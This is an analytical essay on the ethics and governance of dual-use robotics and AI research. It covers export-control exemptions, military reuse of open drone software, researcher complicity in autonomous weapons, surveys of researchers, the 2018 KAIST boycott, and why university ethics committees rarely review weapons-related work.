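The US Export Administration Regulations exempt technology and software from export controls if they arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. A university can lose the exemption by giving a sponsor a veto over publication. The exemption does not cover equipment, or controlled information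 that a sponsor supplies at the start. The United States also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

A well-tested navigation program would therefore be too applied for the European exemption but could qualify for the American one if the laboratory published it freely. Neither exemption depends on how dangerous the work is. Under the American exemption, the laboratory needs no licence partly because it intends to publish, although publication would give an armed group the same access as everyone else.

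Denials are rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 487 denials in 2024, against 133,470 authorisations and notifications. These figures cover all exporters and don't measure how many researchers dropped a collaboration or never realised they needed a licence. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole regulation and invited universities to contribute.

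### Why the life-sciences model transfers badly

Biologists have a more developed system. A 2012 US government policy, since superseded, listed fifteen dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. A federally funded laboratory that planned one of those experiments with one of those agents or toxins needed an extra review. The EU's export list also names viruses individually.

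A similar list for robotics would be much harder to draw up, because it would have to list methods rather than viruses. A laboratory either has a particular virus or does not, and it needs trained staff and containment to work with it. Methods are shared more widely. The same mathematics is used to track a lorry, keep a satellite on course and smooth the readings of a heart monitor, so a list of methods that help weapons find targets would include much of an undergraduate course in control engineering.

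A detector is also easier to copy than a dangerous virus. It is a file that thousands of people may have downloaded by the time anyone objects, whereas someone who wants the virus has to obtain or make a sample. A genetic sequence is a file too, but turning it into a working virus takes laboratory skill.

A detector can't hurt anyone until somebody gets it working with a camera, an aircraft and an explosive, so most individual pieces of robotics research are less dangerous than a listed pathogen. But Righetti and Boulanin argue that few actors besides states can produce nuclear or biological weapons, while any motivated person or group can assemble a crude mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts.

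Part of the biological model may still be useful. It defined seven kinds of experiment by their effects, and roboticists could write a similar list. One entry might cover software that lets a small aircraft find and reach a chosen class of object without satellite positioning or a radio link. That would exclude a control theory textbook but cover a finished navigation and targeting package. It would also cover software for a drone that finds lost hikers, so somebody would still have to review each case.

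### Three cases of reuse

Military users and armed groups have already adopted open robotics software. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a collection of open software that lets a robot's separate programs, such as those for its camera, map and motors, exchange data. Its developers intended it for civilian robots, but Righetti and Boulanin report that a version called ROS-M now supports the development of military robots.

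Betaflight is open-source flight-control software for small multi-rotor drones, popular with hobbyists who race them. It reads the motion sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor to keep the aircraft stable. According to Righetti and Boulanin, Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in drones that destroy themselves by crashing into a target. Stabilising an aircraft does not involve choosing a target, so a drone that runs Betaflight may well have a human pilot until impact.

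Armed groups, including Islamic State, have used shop-bought drones and open-source software for almost a decade. Righetti and Boulanin say these groups have used such tools, including QGround, a program for planning and monitoring drone flights, to carry out attacks and get round no-fly zones.

All three are dual use in the narrow sense, but only the last is clearly misuse. With ROS-M, a military adopted the software openly, and whether Ukraine's use of Betaflight counts as harmful depends on what one thinks of a country using attack drones to defend itself. The cases also don't show how much the open software mattered. Righetti and Boulanin themselves consider cheap commercial drones the main reason improvised ones spread in Ukraine. Without Betaflight, manufacturers might have paid for another flight controller or written one, which would have taken time and money.

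### Computer vision papers and surveillance patents

Patents cite research papers, so they provide a more systematic record of reuse. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 40,000 documents, made up of papers published from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and the patents that cited them.

The team first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. Nearly nine in ten dealt with data about people or the places they use, and 68 per cent with human bodies or body parts. Only 1 per cent dealt solely with something non-human, and the rest were too vague to classify. The team then listed words that indicated people or the places they use, checked each word in ten patents, and dropped the unreliable ones. "Store", for example, usually referred to computer memory. They counted any patent that contained a remaining word as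 a surveillance patent.

Of the vision papers from the 1990s that were cited by any patent, 50 per cent were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s the share was 79 per cent. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840, partly because patents cited many more vision papers in general. The pattern extended beyond a few specialist groups. At 74 per cent of the institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers were cited by surveillance patents.

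Kalluri and colleagues use "surveillance" broadly, for any gathering of data that can be connected to people, so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would probably count along with one for following protesters. The 79 per cent is also a share of only the vision papers that patents cited, and a citation does not prove that anyone built the invention or that it depended on the paper. The study is good evidence that inventors routinely use vision research to detect and analyse people, but weaker evidence of how often this harms anyone.

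The findings of Kalluri and colleagues also complicate the idea of misuse, because they recorded uses that the documents themselves described or demonstrated. If a paper recommends its method for monitoring people in public places, surveillance is one of its intended uses. Other papers were less open about their uses. One defined "objects" to include human body parts, and another never mentioned people in its text but had "person" and "person sitting" among the labels in a figure. Researchers who describe their work as object detection may therefore sincerely tell a reviewer that it has nothing to do with people.

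### Grading the risk of four projects

Hähnel wants to replace the yes-or-no label of "dual-use" with a classification along three dimensions. The first is whether the risk is direct, because someone could use the result itself to do harm, or indirect, because the result could help produce other dangerous technologies. The second is who might misuse it, and the third is who would suffer. The classification combines three views of what makes something dual-use: its own properties, the intentions of its users, and the social setting in which it changes hands. A list of dual-use items captures only their properties, and without a ranking by seriousness it could extend to knives and computers.

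The classification works quite well for a surgical robot. Army surgeons could use one, so it is dual-use in the narrow sense, and its mechanical arm might match an entry on the export list. The risk of misuse is direct, but someone would need access to the machine or its controls to misuse it, and the victim would be the patient. Righetti and Boulanin likewise rate an open surgical robot as a lower risk than drone flight software, which is more likely to be misused and can cause harm on a larger scale.

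A much more worrying case is a well-documented navigation package that runs on a cheap processor and guides a drone by camera when satellite signals fail. A delivery company would want it, and so would an armed group or an army whose enemy jams those signals. Each could install it with little further work, and the people at risk could be anywhere within the drone's range. If the package has worked in field trials, it is also well above the readiness levels covered by the European exemption for basic research.

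A swarm algorithm for disaster response is harder to classify. It could divide a battlefield among twenty aircraft as easily as a flooded town. Turning it into a weapon would require warheads, reliable communications and a way of finding targets. An army or an arms company is therefore more likely to misuse it than a lone attacker, at least while the algorithm exists only in simulation. Tested code for a popular flight controller would make it usable by more people.

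A theory paper on reinforcement learning might prove how many attempts a program needs to learn a task. Someone may eventually use the result to train a weapon's controller, but nobody can identify that person, or the victims, in advance. In Europe this is plainly basic research. The risk is indirect on Hähnel's first dimension. Hähnel also classifies much of the risk from large language models as indirect, because people could use them to design other dangerous technologies. The theory paper and the language model clearly don't deserve the same scrutiny, so the classification needs to measure how likely and how serious the misuse would be. Righetti and Boulanin supply part of this by considering how mature the work is, how its makers distribute it, and how much skill a misuser would need.

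### Whether the label is too broad

Hähnel reports that some critics think the concept of dual use no longer works, because whole societies now use these technologies and the old distinction between kinds of use has become hard to draw. Three of the four projects above have an obvious military use, and the fourth might acquire one. If nearly all research is dual-use, a laboratory learns nothing about what to do next by asking whether its own research is.

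There is some evidence that a general worry about dual use doesn't much change what researchers do. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language-technology researchers in 2022. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked about prevention, 32 per cent said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. The respondents were volunteers, and 256 people had started the survey, so those who finished were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

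Kaffee and colleagues narrow the definition to malicious reuse. This excludes biased translation software but still includes most of vision and robotics, since someone could maliciously reuse nearly any tool for finding or following things. Export lawyers narrow the term much further with numerical thresholds, which give definite answers but miss a great deal of robotics software that people could misuse.

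The better reply is to treat "dual-use" as a reason to look more closely, and to base the decision on more specific questions. Righetti and Boulanin propose an assessment that considers how likely and how severe misuse would be, and that can lead to anything from full release to withholding the work. A laboratory could also ask what its release would let someone do that they can't already do with public tools. The tenth vehicle detector of similar quality adds very little, while the first free navigation package that works under jamming may add a lot. The weakness of this question is that ten laboratories can each make a small improvement and truthfully answer "very little", but together give an armed group something it could not have built.

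## Whether researchers are responsible for weapons others build

Suppose an arms company combines small improvements from ten robotics laboratories in a loitering munition, and the munition destroys a family's car that its detector took for a rocket launcher. The officer who launched it, the army and the company are the obvious people to blame. The case for blaming the laboratories too has four premises:

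1. The researchers' work contributed to the weapon.
2. They could have foreseen this kind of use.
3. The use was wrong, or carried a grave risk of wrongful harm.
4. They could have acted otherwise at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, the researchers share moral, though not legal, responsibility for the deaths, even if many other people share it too. The argument also applies before anyone has died, because researchers who can see that the premises will probably come true have a reason to act differently now. This earlier use of the argument matters more in practice, since a company doesn't have to tell a laboratory what it has built.

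### Causing a harm and being complicit in it

The laboratories contributed to the weapon but did not cause the deaths, because the company chose to build the munition and the officer chose to launch it. The laboratories are therefore at most complicit, meaning they are responsible for their part in a wrong that others committed.

Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, lists four degrees of complicity: knowingly contributing to a wrongful act, causing or encouraging someone else to commit it, encouraging other people to tolerate it, and merely disagreeing that it is wrong. A scientist whose published method is used in an attack doesn't fit any of these neatly. Ehni compares this scientist to someone who leaves a pile of stones in the street, which is usually innocent but is negligent if the person should have known that people nearby were looking for stones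 to throw through windows.

An engineer who adapts a vehicle detector to a munition's infrared camera under contract is knowingly contributing to a weapon. A free navigation package that works under jamming is a ready-made component that several armies want and any of them can use. A theory paper on reinforcement learning is closer to teaching general knowledge than to supplying a component.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, call AI researchers "implicated subjects", people who contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it without controlling it. The benefits include research money, high salaries and social status. They use the term to urge researchers to act together, rather than to assign guilt. Because the term describes almost everyone in the field, it is less useful to a laboratory deciding whether to publish a particular file.

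### Is knowledge neutral?

The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin once dismissed a magazine's science story on cruise missiles as "not science but technology and engineering", and left the use of knowledge to politicians and engineers. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this attitude scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may choose what to study without judging how others will use the results.

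Douglas replies that we don't accept Guillemin's defence from people who make other tools. A firm that sells a cleaning chemical should consider whether its customers are making illegal drugs with it. Knowledge may be valuable in itself, but if that value outweighed everything else, governments should fund hospitals and schools only as far as they helped science. The defence is weaker still in robotics, where much of the output is working code.

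A better version of the objection depends on what the designer made the thing for. It comes from the philosopher John Forge, although he thinks all weapons research is wrong. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), an exchange with the defence ethicist Jai Galliott, Forge holds designers responsible for an artefact's primary purpose. A rifle's primary purpose is to kill, whereas a lorry's is to haul goods, so the lorry's designer is not responsible if a terrorist drives it into a crowd. By this reasoning, the makers of a traffic detector are not responsible even if an army puts it in a weapon.

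Designers' intentions are a sensible starting point for judging responsibility, but what designers learn later also matters. If a lorry maker knew that one buyer in three was planning an attack, few people would accept "we designed it for goods" as an excuse. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones makes the related argument that researchers' intentions account for only a narrow part of responsibility, because institutions, funders and governments also shape what happens to the work. For Williams-Jones, responsibility depends on who can notice a risk and act on it.

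### How much researchers can foresee

Other people may work for years on a tracking algorithm before it is used in a strike, and nobody can predict who will use it. Douglas accepts this but denies that it makes forecasts worthless. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon and known groups want that weapon. A government deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war is just as uncertain about where the arms will end up, and few people think it may therefore ignore the question.

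The second premise requires only that researchers could foresee the kind of use, not the date or the victims. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, another philosopher, Heather Douglas, applies a similar standard to dangerous viruses. The people who release a virus are most to blame, but the scientists who supplied the knowledge may share the blame, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

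How easily a contributor can foresee a use changes over time. An early contributor to Betaflight, the flight-control software for hobby drones, could hardly have expected Ukrainian manufacturers to put it in attack drones. Someone who adds a feature in 2026 can easily find out that manufacturers do this. That person has to decide whether to approve of the use, and may well do so.

Forecasting also takes time away from research. Thomas Douglas suggests that a specialist agency could do most of the forecasting, or that scientists could use rules of thumb, such as treating work with an obvious application in war as more likely to have a military use.

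### Whether refusing makes a difference

If one laboratory refuses to do a piece of work, another may do it a few months later. Douglas has some evidence that restraint can still slow a field. In January 2012, researchers who had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets agreed with colleagues to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it.

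Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else would publish an equally good navigation package if a researcher did not. Refusing to publish still prevents a tenth of the expected harm and may delay the rest. It also deprives the public of a tenth of the expected benefit, so whether to refuse depends on how the harm and benefit compare. A tenth of the risk is probably too small to worry about for one more vehicle detector, but it might matter for the first free package that lets any armed group fly through jamming.

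A more discouraging objection is that the weapon will get built whatever anyone does. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone video, and several resigned. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) recounts that Google then announced it would not renew the contract. The protest changed who did the work, and perhaps how quickly, but the Pentagon continued the programme and used Maven in the 2026 war on Iran.

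Douglas has a reply that doesn't depend on whether refusing changes the outcome. Many people think they should limit their carbon emissions even if their own share makes no measurable difference, because they don't want to belong to a group that is doing wrong together. A researcher could refuse weapons work for the same reason. This explains why a futile refusal might still be right, although it does more to protect the researcher's integrity than the people a weapon might harm.

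If one person's refusal makes no difference because someone else would take the job, that person's participation makes no difference either. A researcher therefore can't use this argument to excuse joining a weapons project and also claim credit for helping to defend the country.

### What it costs, and who else could do it

Refusing military work is riskier for some than for others. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia urge researchers to turn down military money and collaborations where they can, but accept that early-career staff have less freedom than tenured professors, and that international students may face extra risks if they protest. Companies can also be penalized for refusing. In March 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* described how the Pentagon had barred Anthropic's model because the company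 would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

Ehni therefore treats the duty to stop dangerous research as what Kant called an imperfect duty, which is real but leaves people to judge when and how to fulfil it. Ehni also wants scientific institutions to take as much of the burden as possible off individuals.

Douglas thinks the most promising defence of researchers is a division of moral labour. A defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves justice to the court. Scientists could likewise pursue the truth and leave misuse to regulators, who would know more about security and would not have to repeat the same assessment in every laboratory. But the lawyer's role is acceptable because there is a judge. Douglas points out that research ethics committees are not generally told to consider misuse, and the draft UN rules would not apply to civilian laboratories.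 Researchers therefore have some of the regulator's responsibility until somebody else takes it on.

### The case for taking part

The third premise has so far been assumed. In a 2020 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, the reply to objectors is that no one really knows whether AI weapons are inherently evil. Many researchers would go further and say that helping to build them can be a duty.

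Refusing to work on weapons also has victims when a state is under attack, which is the usual example. The New York Academy of Sciences' *Scientists and War* reports the historian Daniel Kevles's account of how the German attacks of 1940 persuaded American physicists that social responsibility now meant doing whatever they could against the fascist threat. A Ukrainian engineer who knows how to guide a drone through the jamming of the army shelling her city could say the same today.

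Galliott turns this into a general principle: the more power and knowledge people have, the more they ought to do when problems arise. Galliott argues that states need people to act as their tools, and that a designer may even do wrong by refusing work that everyone else has sanctioned. There is also a duty to soldiers. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, which Strawser used to defend remotely piloted drones in a just war. Under this principle, commanders need a good reason to send a patrol to search a valley if a machine can search it as well.

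Public opinion shifts the same way when another country is building the weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them, which is still far from the unanimous mandate in Galliott's example.

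Forge replies that designs outlast the wars that justified them. The Soviet Union was right to build T-34 tanks to fight Germany, but it used tanks of the same design to crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. No designer can have good reason to believe that a weapon will have *only* justified uses, so Forge concludes that nobody should design weapons.

This is stricter than Forge's own principle, which allows someone to provide a new means of harm if there is good reason to think it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. A weapon could meet that test despite some unjust uses, and an engineer facing an invasion might reasonably think that theirs does. Forge could answer that nobody can estimate decades of future harm, but that would justify caution rather than a rule without exceptions.

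The duty of defence supports working for a particular state in a just war, but not putting the code online, where the invader can download it too. The duty also doesn't imply that the weapon must choose its own targets. A drone that loses its radio link near the end of its flight can home in on a vehicle its pilot has already picked, and the ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon.

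### Arkin's argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge. They also shoot too soon, because waiting for certainty could get them killed. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it is surer of its target, even if that means losing the machine. It doesn't panic, and it can record what it did. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks any that break them.

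If an imperfect autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, researchers who could have built it and declined would have let civilians die whom it would have spared. Those researchers, rather than the ones willing to build it, would then have to justify their choice.

One problem is that comparing an autonomous weapon with a frightened soldier leaves out other options. The pilot of a remotely operated drone is also out of danger, and an army could add Arkin's governor to a weapon that still needs a person's approval. Avoiding fear is a good reason to keep people out of range, but a weak one for letting the weapon select targets.

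Many civilian deaths also have nothing to do with fear. By every account of the Minab school strike, the military's intelligence was out of date, and a governor that consulted the same records would have allowed the launch. The army that owns a weapon also sets its rules. Some soldiers will refuse a commander's order to commit a massacre, but a technician can switch a governor off. Bellaby adds in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that complex learning machines only seem to make their own decisions, which gives the false impression that their operators are shielded from responsibility.

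Arkin may still be right about what machines could one day do. Whether he is depends partly on measurements that someone would have to make, as do the tolerance levels that Simpson and Müller want regulators to set.

### Research that makes weapons safer

Some technical work is meant mainly to restrain weapons. Galliott asks why a weapon's seeker couldn't recognise a red cross and abort the strike, or why designers couldn't program in the locations of schools and hospitals. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt propose eleven ethical principles for designers to embed in military AI. Other projects might teach a detector to reject objects it wasn't trained on, or make a stop command arrive sooner.

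Supporters see this as the most useful oversight a researcher can provide, because armies already use weapons that choose their own targets and a diplomat can't find the fault in a neural network. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an article in The Conversation, says its writer refused to sign a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons for these reasons. It argues that researchers should find out by experiment which military duties a machine can and can't perform, so that governments can base policy on the results.

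Opponents think such work helps to make the weapons acceptable. Poison gas is a precedent. According to the New York Academy of Sciences, some American veterans of the First World War later called gas a "humane weapon" that had ended the war sooner, and this claim, along with lobbying by the gas industry, helped the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service win generous research funding. A safety researcher might be complicit in the third of Ehni's ways, by encouraging others to tolerate a wrong. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, quoted in Computer Weekly, thinks calls for restraint in military AI are already "increasingly drowned out" by companies with products to sell and policymakers enamoured of the technology.

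A safer weapon can also do more harm in total. In the earlier example of four launchers among 400 civilian vehicles, the munition system made two wrong strikes per search. If a researcher halves its false-alarm rate, it makes one. But if the army is reassured and flies three times as many searches, the system makes three wrong strikes instead of two.

Much therefore depends on whether the army would use the weapon anyway. The Harpy is already in service, so an engineer who enabled it to turn away when people come close to its target would probably save lives. But if an army is holding back a camera-guided munition that mistakes tractors for launchers, an engineer who fixes this fault may remove the last obstacle to its use.

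Testing a weapon also differs from fixing it, because a test can count against the weapon if the tester is free to report the result. A researcher who measures the false-alarm rate in snow and publishes it gives the weapon's opponents the same facts as its buyers. If the ministry can suppress bad results and advertise good ones, the researcher mostly lends the ministry credibility. Anyone considering such a project could start by asking for the right to publish failures.

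### What researchers think

In the best-known survey, now several years old, Zhang and colleagues (2021) questioned 524 people who had published at leading AI and machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. A strong majority wanted institutions to review work for possible harms before publication.

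People in industry seemed more relaxed about military work in general. In spring 2020 Aiken and colleagues asked 160 AI professionals at US companies about projects funded by the Pentagon. About 38 per cent felt positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and fewer than a quarter negative. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. The two surveys are compatible, because a Pentagon project may involve supply lines or disaster relief. However, only 4 per cent of those invited replied, and people with strong feelings either way may have been more likely to reply.

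*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent survey, analysed 4,260 responses from 2024. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. It isn't clear how many of them would count the writer of a tracking paper as a creator of the weapon that uses it, and they may have been thinking of companies that sell finished products. Respondents were also much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education.

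Students entering the field seem less troubled. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Of the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 per cent were not concerned about military use of their labour and 30 per cent were. They guessed that only 17 per cent of the field shared the concern, so a student with doubts may feel more alone than they are. Of the job considerations the researchers listed, they ranked pay highest and ethical concerns lowest.

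Their explanations included several of the objections above. Some said that an employer would hire someone else. Others distinguished providing cloud services to the military from working on arms directly, which is roughly Forge's distinction between a lorry and a rifle. The sample is small, and many of the students were worried about finding any job at all, which affects the trade-offs they would accept.

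### The open letter and the pledge

The 2015 open letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 2,400 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the time the article in The Conversation appeared. They predicted an arms race that would make such weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and feared that military uses would tarnish their field. The article's writer replied that AI was "born tarnished" because Alan Turing's wartime work served military intelligence. The writer also noted that the letter did not call for a ban on defensive weapons, on which many governments had already spent billions.

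The signatories of a 2018 pledge went further and promised not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. A robotics researcher writing in The Conversation about a year later thought that this "missed the crux of the danger". Most people who write the relevant papers and software aren't trying to make weapons, but their work may enable others with little expertise to do so. The pledge covers an engineer who knowingly works on a munition, but not a researcher whose published work others use to build one. Signing it also requires no change from anyone who never planned to build a weapon, so the number of signatures shows how widely people disapprove of these weapons, not how much work they turned down.

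### The KAIST boycott

In 2018, AI and robotics researchers boycotted KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities, after it opened a Research Centre for the Convergence of National Defence and Artificial Intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Times Higher Education reported that Korean media had linked the centre to unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott KAIST* (2018), the organisers also objected to Hanwha's record, which included cluster munitions and a sentry robot that they described as fully autonomous.

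Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March. In an open letter released on 4 April, 56 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, announced that they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave an assurance that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Shin denied any intention of developing killer robots. Walsh thought KAIST's response still left "some questions unanswered", according to CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing 'killer robots'*. By 9 April the researchers had accepted Shin's public assurances and called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

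So 56 people obtained a public commitment in less than a week and gave up almost nothing to get it. They were also harder to replace than a company's engineers, because a university can't easily find substitutes for well-known foreign colleagues who refuse to visit or work with it.

It is much less clear that they changed any research. KAIST denied that it had planned such weapons, so it may have given up nothing. According to NDTV, the university said the centre would work on command and control, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects. A camera-guided munition also needs navigation, tracking and recognition. The researchers had not asked KAIST to stop doing weapons research. Their closing statement, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build 'killer robots'*,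 welcomed KAIST's commitment to the "responsible use" of AI in developing weapons.

Shin's promise also depended on the phrase "meaningful human control", which had no agreed meaning. To check whether KAIST was keeping the promise, someone would have had to define the phrase, read the centre's contracts with Hanwha, and find out for each project who would decide what the finished machine attacked.

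## Why ordinary university ethics review misses weapons-related research

Universities created research ethics committees to protect the people whom researchers study. A project that doesn't study people may therefore never come before one, even though the committee is the obvious body to check a promise like KAIST's.

### What triggers a review

Ethics committees grew out of medical research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British report on how these committees handle AI, traces some of their principles to scandals such as the Tuskegee study. In that study, US government researchers deceived 399 Black men with syphilis and withheld the cure.

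A researcher typically starts by filling in a checklist about risks to participants, such as whether the study involves children or deception. One or two members of the ethics committee can approve a low-risk study, and the full committee considers the rest. It looks at whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, who will see their data, and whether the study justifies the risk to them.

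In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires a board of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The board can refuse a study, demand changes, or suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes participants unexpected serious harm. University officials may stop an approved study, but they may not approve one that the board has refused.

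University ethics boards' powers cover only federally conducted, funded or regulated research that has a "human subject", meaning a living person from whom researchers obtain information by dealing with them, or whose identifiable private information they use. Experiments on live animals usually go to a separate committee.

Suppose a laboratory writes an algorithm that lets twenty drones search an area together. If it tests the algorithm only in simulation, there are no human subjects, so the ethics board has nothing to review. If it then asks volunteers to supervise the swarm on a screen, it probably needs approval, because the volunteers are participants. The board will ask whether they consented and how the laboratory will store their data, but it has no particular reason to ask what the swarm is for.

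A study that adds cameras may still avoid full ethics review. The American rules exempt many studies that only observe people in public, provided that nobody can readily identify them from the recordings. They also exempt the reuse of identifiable information that is already public, so a laboratory could train a vehicle detector on published aerial photographs without a full review. The rules do not count authorised operational activities in support of defence as research, which leaves each agency to decide which activities qualify.

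Even research about people can pass ethics review if it doesn't count as research on human subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes two facial recognition studies that passed this way because they used images from the internet. One inferred people's sexual orientation, and the other recognised members of China's Uighur minority. A committee that has no grounds to stop research on identifying a persecuted minority is unlikely to stop research on tracking lorries.

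### The rule against weighing distant effects

When a project does reach an American board, the board must decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable given any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the project may produce. But under section 46.111 of the rules, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as a risk. The clause still appears in the Justice Department's copy of the rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

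A board could therefore refuse the drone supervision study if the headsets made volunteers sick, but it should not refuse because an army might use the swarm to find people to kill. The board may count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour, but it may not count against the study the harm that people could later do with that knowledge.

University ethics boards miss weapons-related research mainly because of their purpose. In 1974 Congress required institutions that wanted federal health-research money to set up boards to protect the rights of human subjects. A board can protect a volunteer from the risks of a drone experiment without predicting how the research might be used in war.

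The clause gives effects on public policy as its example, which suggests it is also meant to stop boards from blocking research that might reach unwelcome conclusions. If boards could weigh such effects, one might refuse a study of benefit fraud because ministers could use the findings to cut benefits.

Similar worries came up when the US health department, HHS (1981), rewrote its rules. It had proposed that boards also review research it didn't fund. Most of the nearly 100 people and organisations that commented opposed this. Some said that it would intrude on academic freedom, or that compulsory advance review would violate the First Amendment. The department dropped the idea, partly because its lawyers found no clear mandate for it in the 1974 law. It also exempted most social science so that boards could concentrate on the projects that most needed their attention.

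The limit makes sense for a board whose job is to protect participants. It becomes a problem when a university has no other body that considers how people might use the research. The federal rules do not prevent a university from creating such a body, since they let university officials refuse a project for their own reasons.

British committees have a similar scope in practice, although the American clause does not apply to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committees traditionally deal with harm done in the course of research, leave most questions of research honesty to journals and whistleblowers, and do not assess wider effects on society, including misuse.

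### Expertise and timing

A university's existing ethics committee would probably struggle if it were simply told to consider weapons. Drawing on published studies, eight interviews and workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, the institute found that committee members are often unpaid volunteers who lack the time and training to review AI properly. Many know neither the technical methods nor the field in which they will be used. They tend to concentrate on data protection, where the law provides definite questions.

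Reviewing a drone project takes a different kind of knowledge. A reviewer would have to judge how much a new navigation package adds to tools that are already public. A committee can ask an outside specialist, but only if someone notices that it needs one.

Committees also usually assess a project only once, before it begins, when its uses are hardest to foresee. A swarm project might start as a simulation, acquire a defence partner in its second year and end with tested code for a popular flight controller. American boards review some approved studies again at least once a year, but those reviews still focus on the participants.

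The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again before they publish. It also wanted committees to include people from more disciplines and to ask researchers for a statement of their work's effects on society. According to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, a British research council built the recommendations into its Responsible AI programme. Funding more work on responsible AI is useful, but it doesn't by itself change what a university committee must ask.

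Extra reviews help only if reviewers ask the right questions. By 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was reviewing projects at several stages, but campaigners who read its 97-page guide to AI ethics and safety in the public sector found no mention of military uses.

### Thirteen British institutions

Those campaigners belonged to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose investigation provides the most detailed evidence here on how universities treat weapons-related work. Between July 2021 and March 2022, its student fellows searched the internet for relevant projects, sent freedom of information requests, and interviewed researchers and university representatives. *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 13 institutions: the Alan Turing Institute, Cranfield, Imperial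 College London, University College London (UCL), Birmingham, Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Manchester, Oxford, Southampton, Strathclyde and Warwick.

They found at least 65 recent or ongoing projects that could contribute to autonomous weapons, and rated 17 of them as higher risk. They also found at least six relevant spin-out companies and at least six doctoral training centres with defence partners. They used these ratings:

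| Rating | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The purpose is to contribute to weapons, targeting or military tactics such as swarming. The work could make weapons more automated, and the money comes from the Ministry of Defence or a contractor with a record in military autonomy. | Better sensors, funded by a multinational defence contractor |
| Medium | Dual-use work in fields such as robotics, computing or sensors that might contribute to autonomous weapons if nobody controls its use | Software for self-driving vehicles |
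| Lower | No immediately apparent military or dual-use application in autonomous technology | A framework for regulating autonomous technology |
| Insufficient information | Too little public information for a rating | A project with only a one-sentence description |

None of the 13 institutions mentioned autonomous weapons or military research in its research ethics policies. The fellows sent more than 15 freedom of information requests. Four institutions had not replied after three months, and the others withheld some or all of the information. Cranfield said that replying about its funding for autonomous systems would exceed the legal cost limit. Manchester disclosed that its electrical engineering department had received £106,681 from the missile maker MBDA in 2020 and 2021, but gave no details of the projects.

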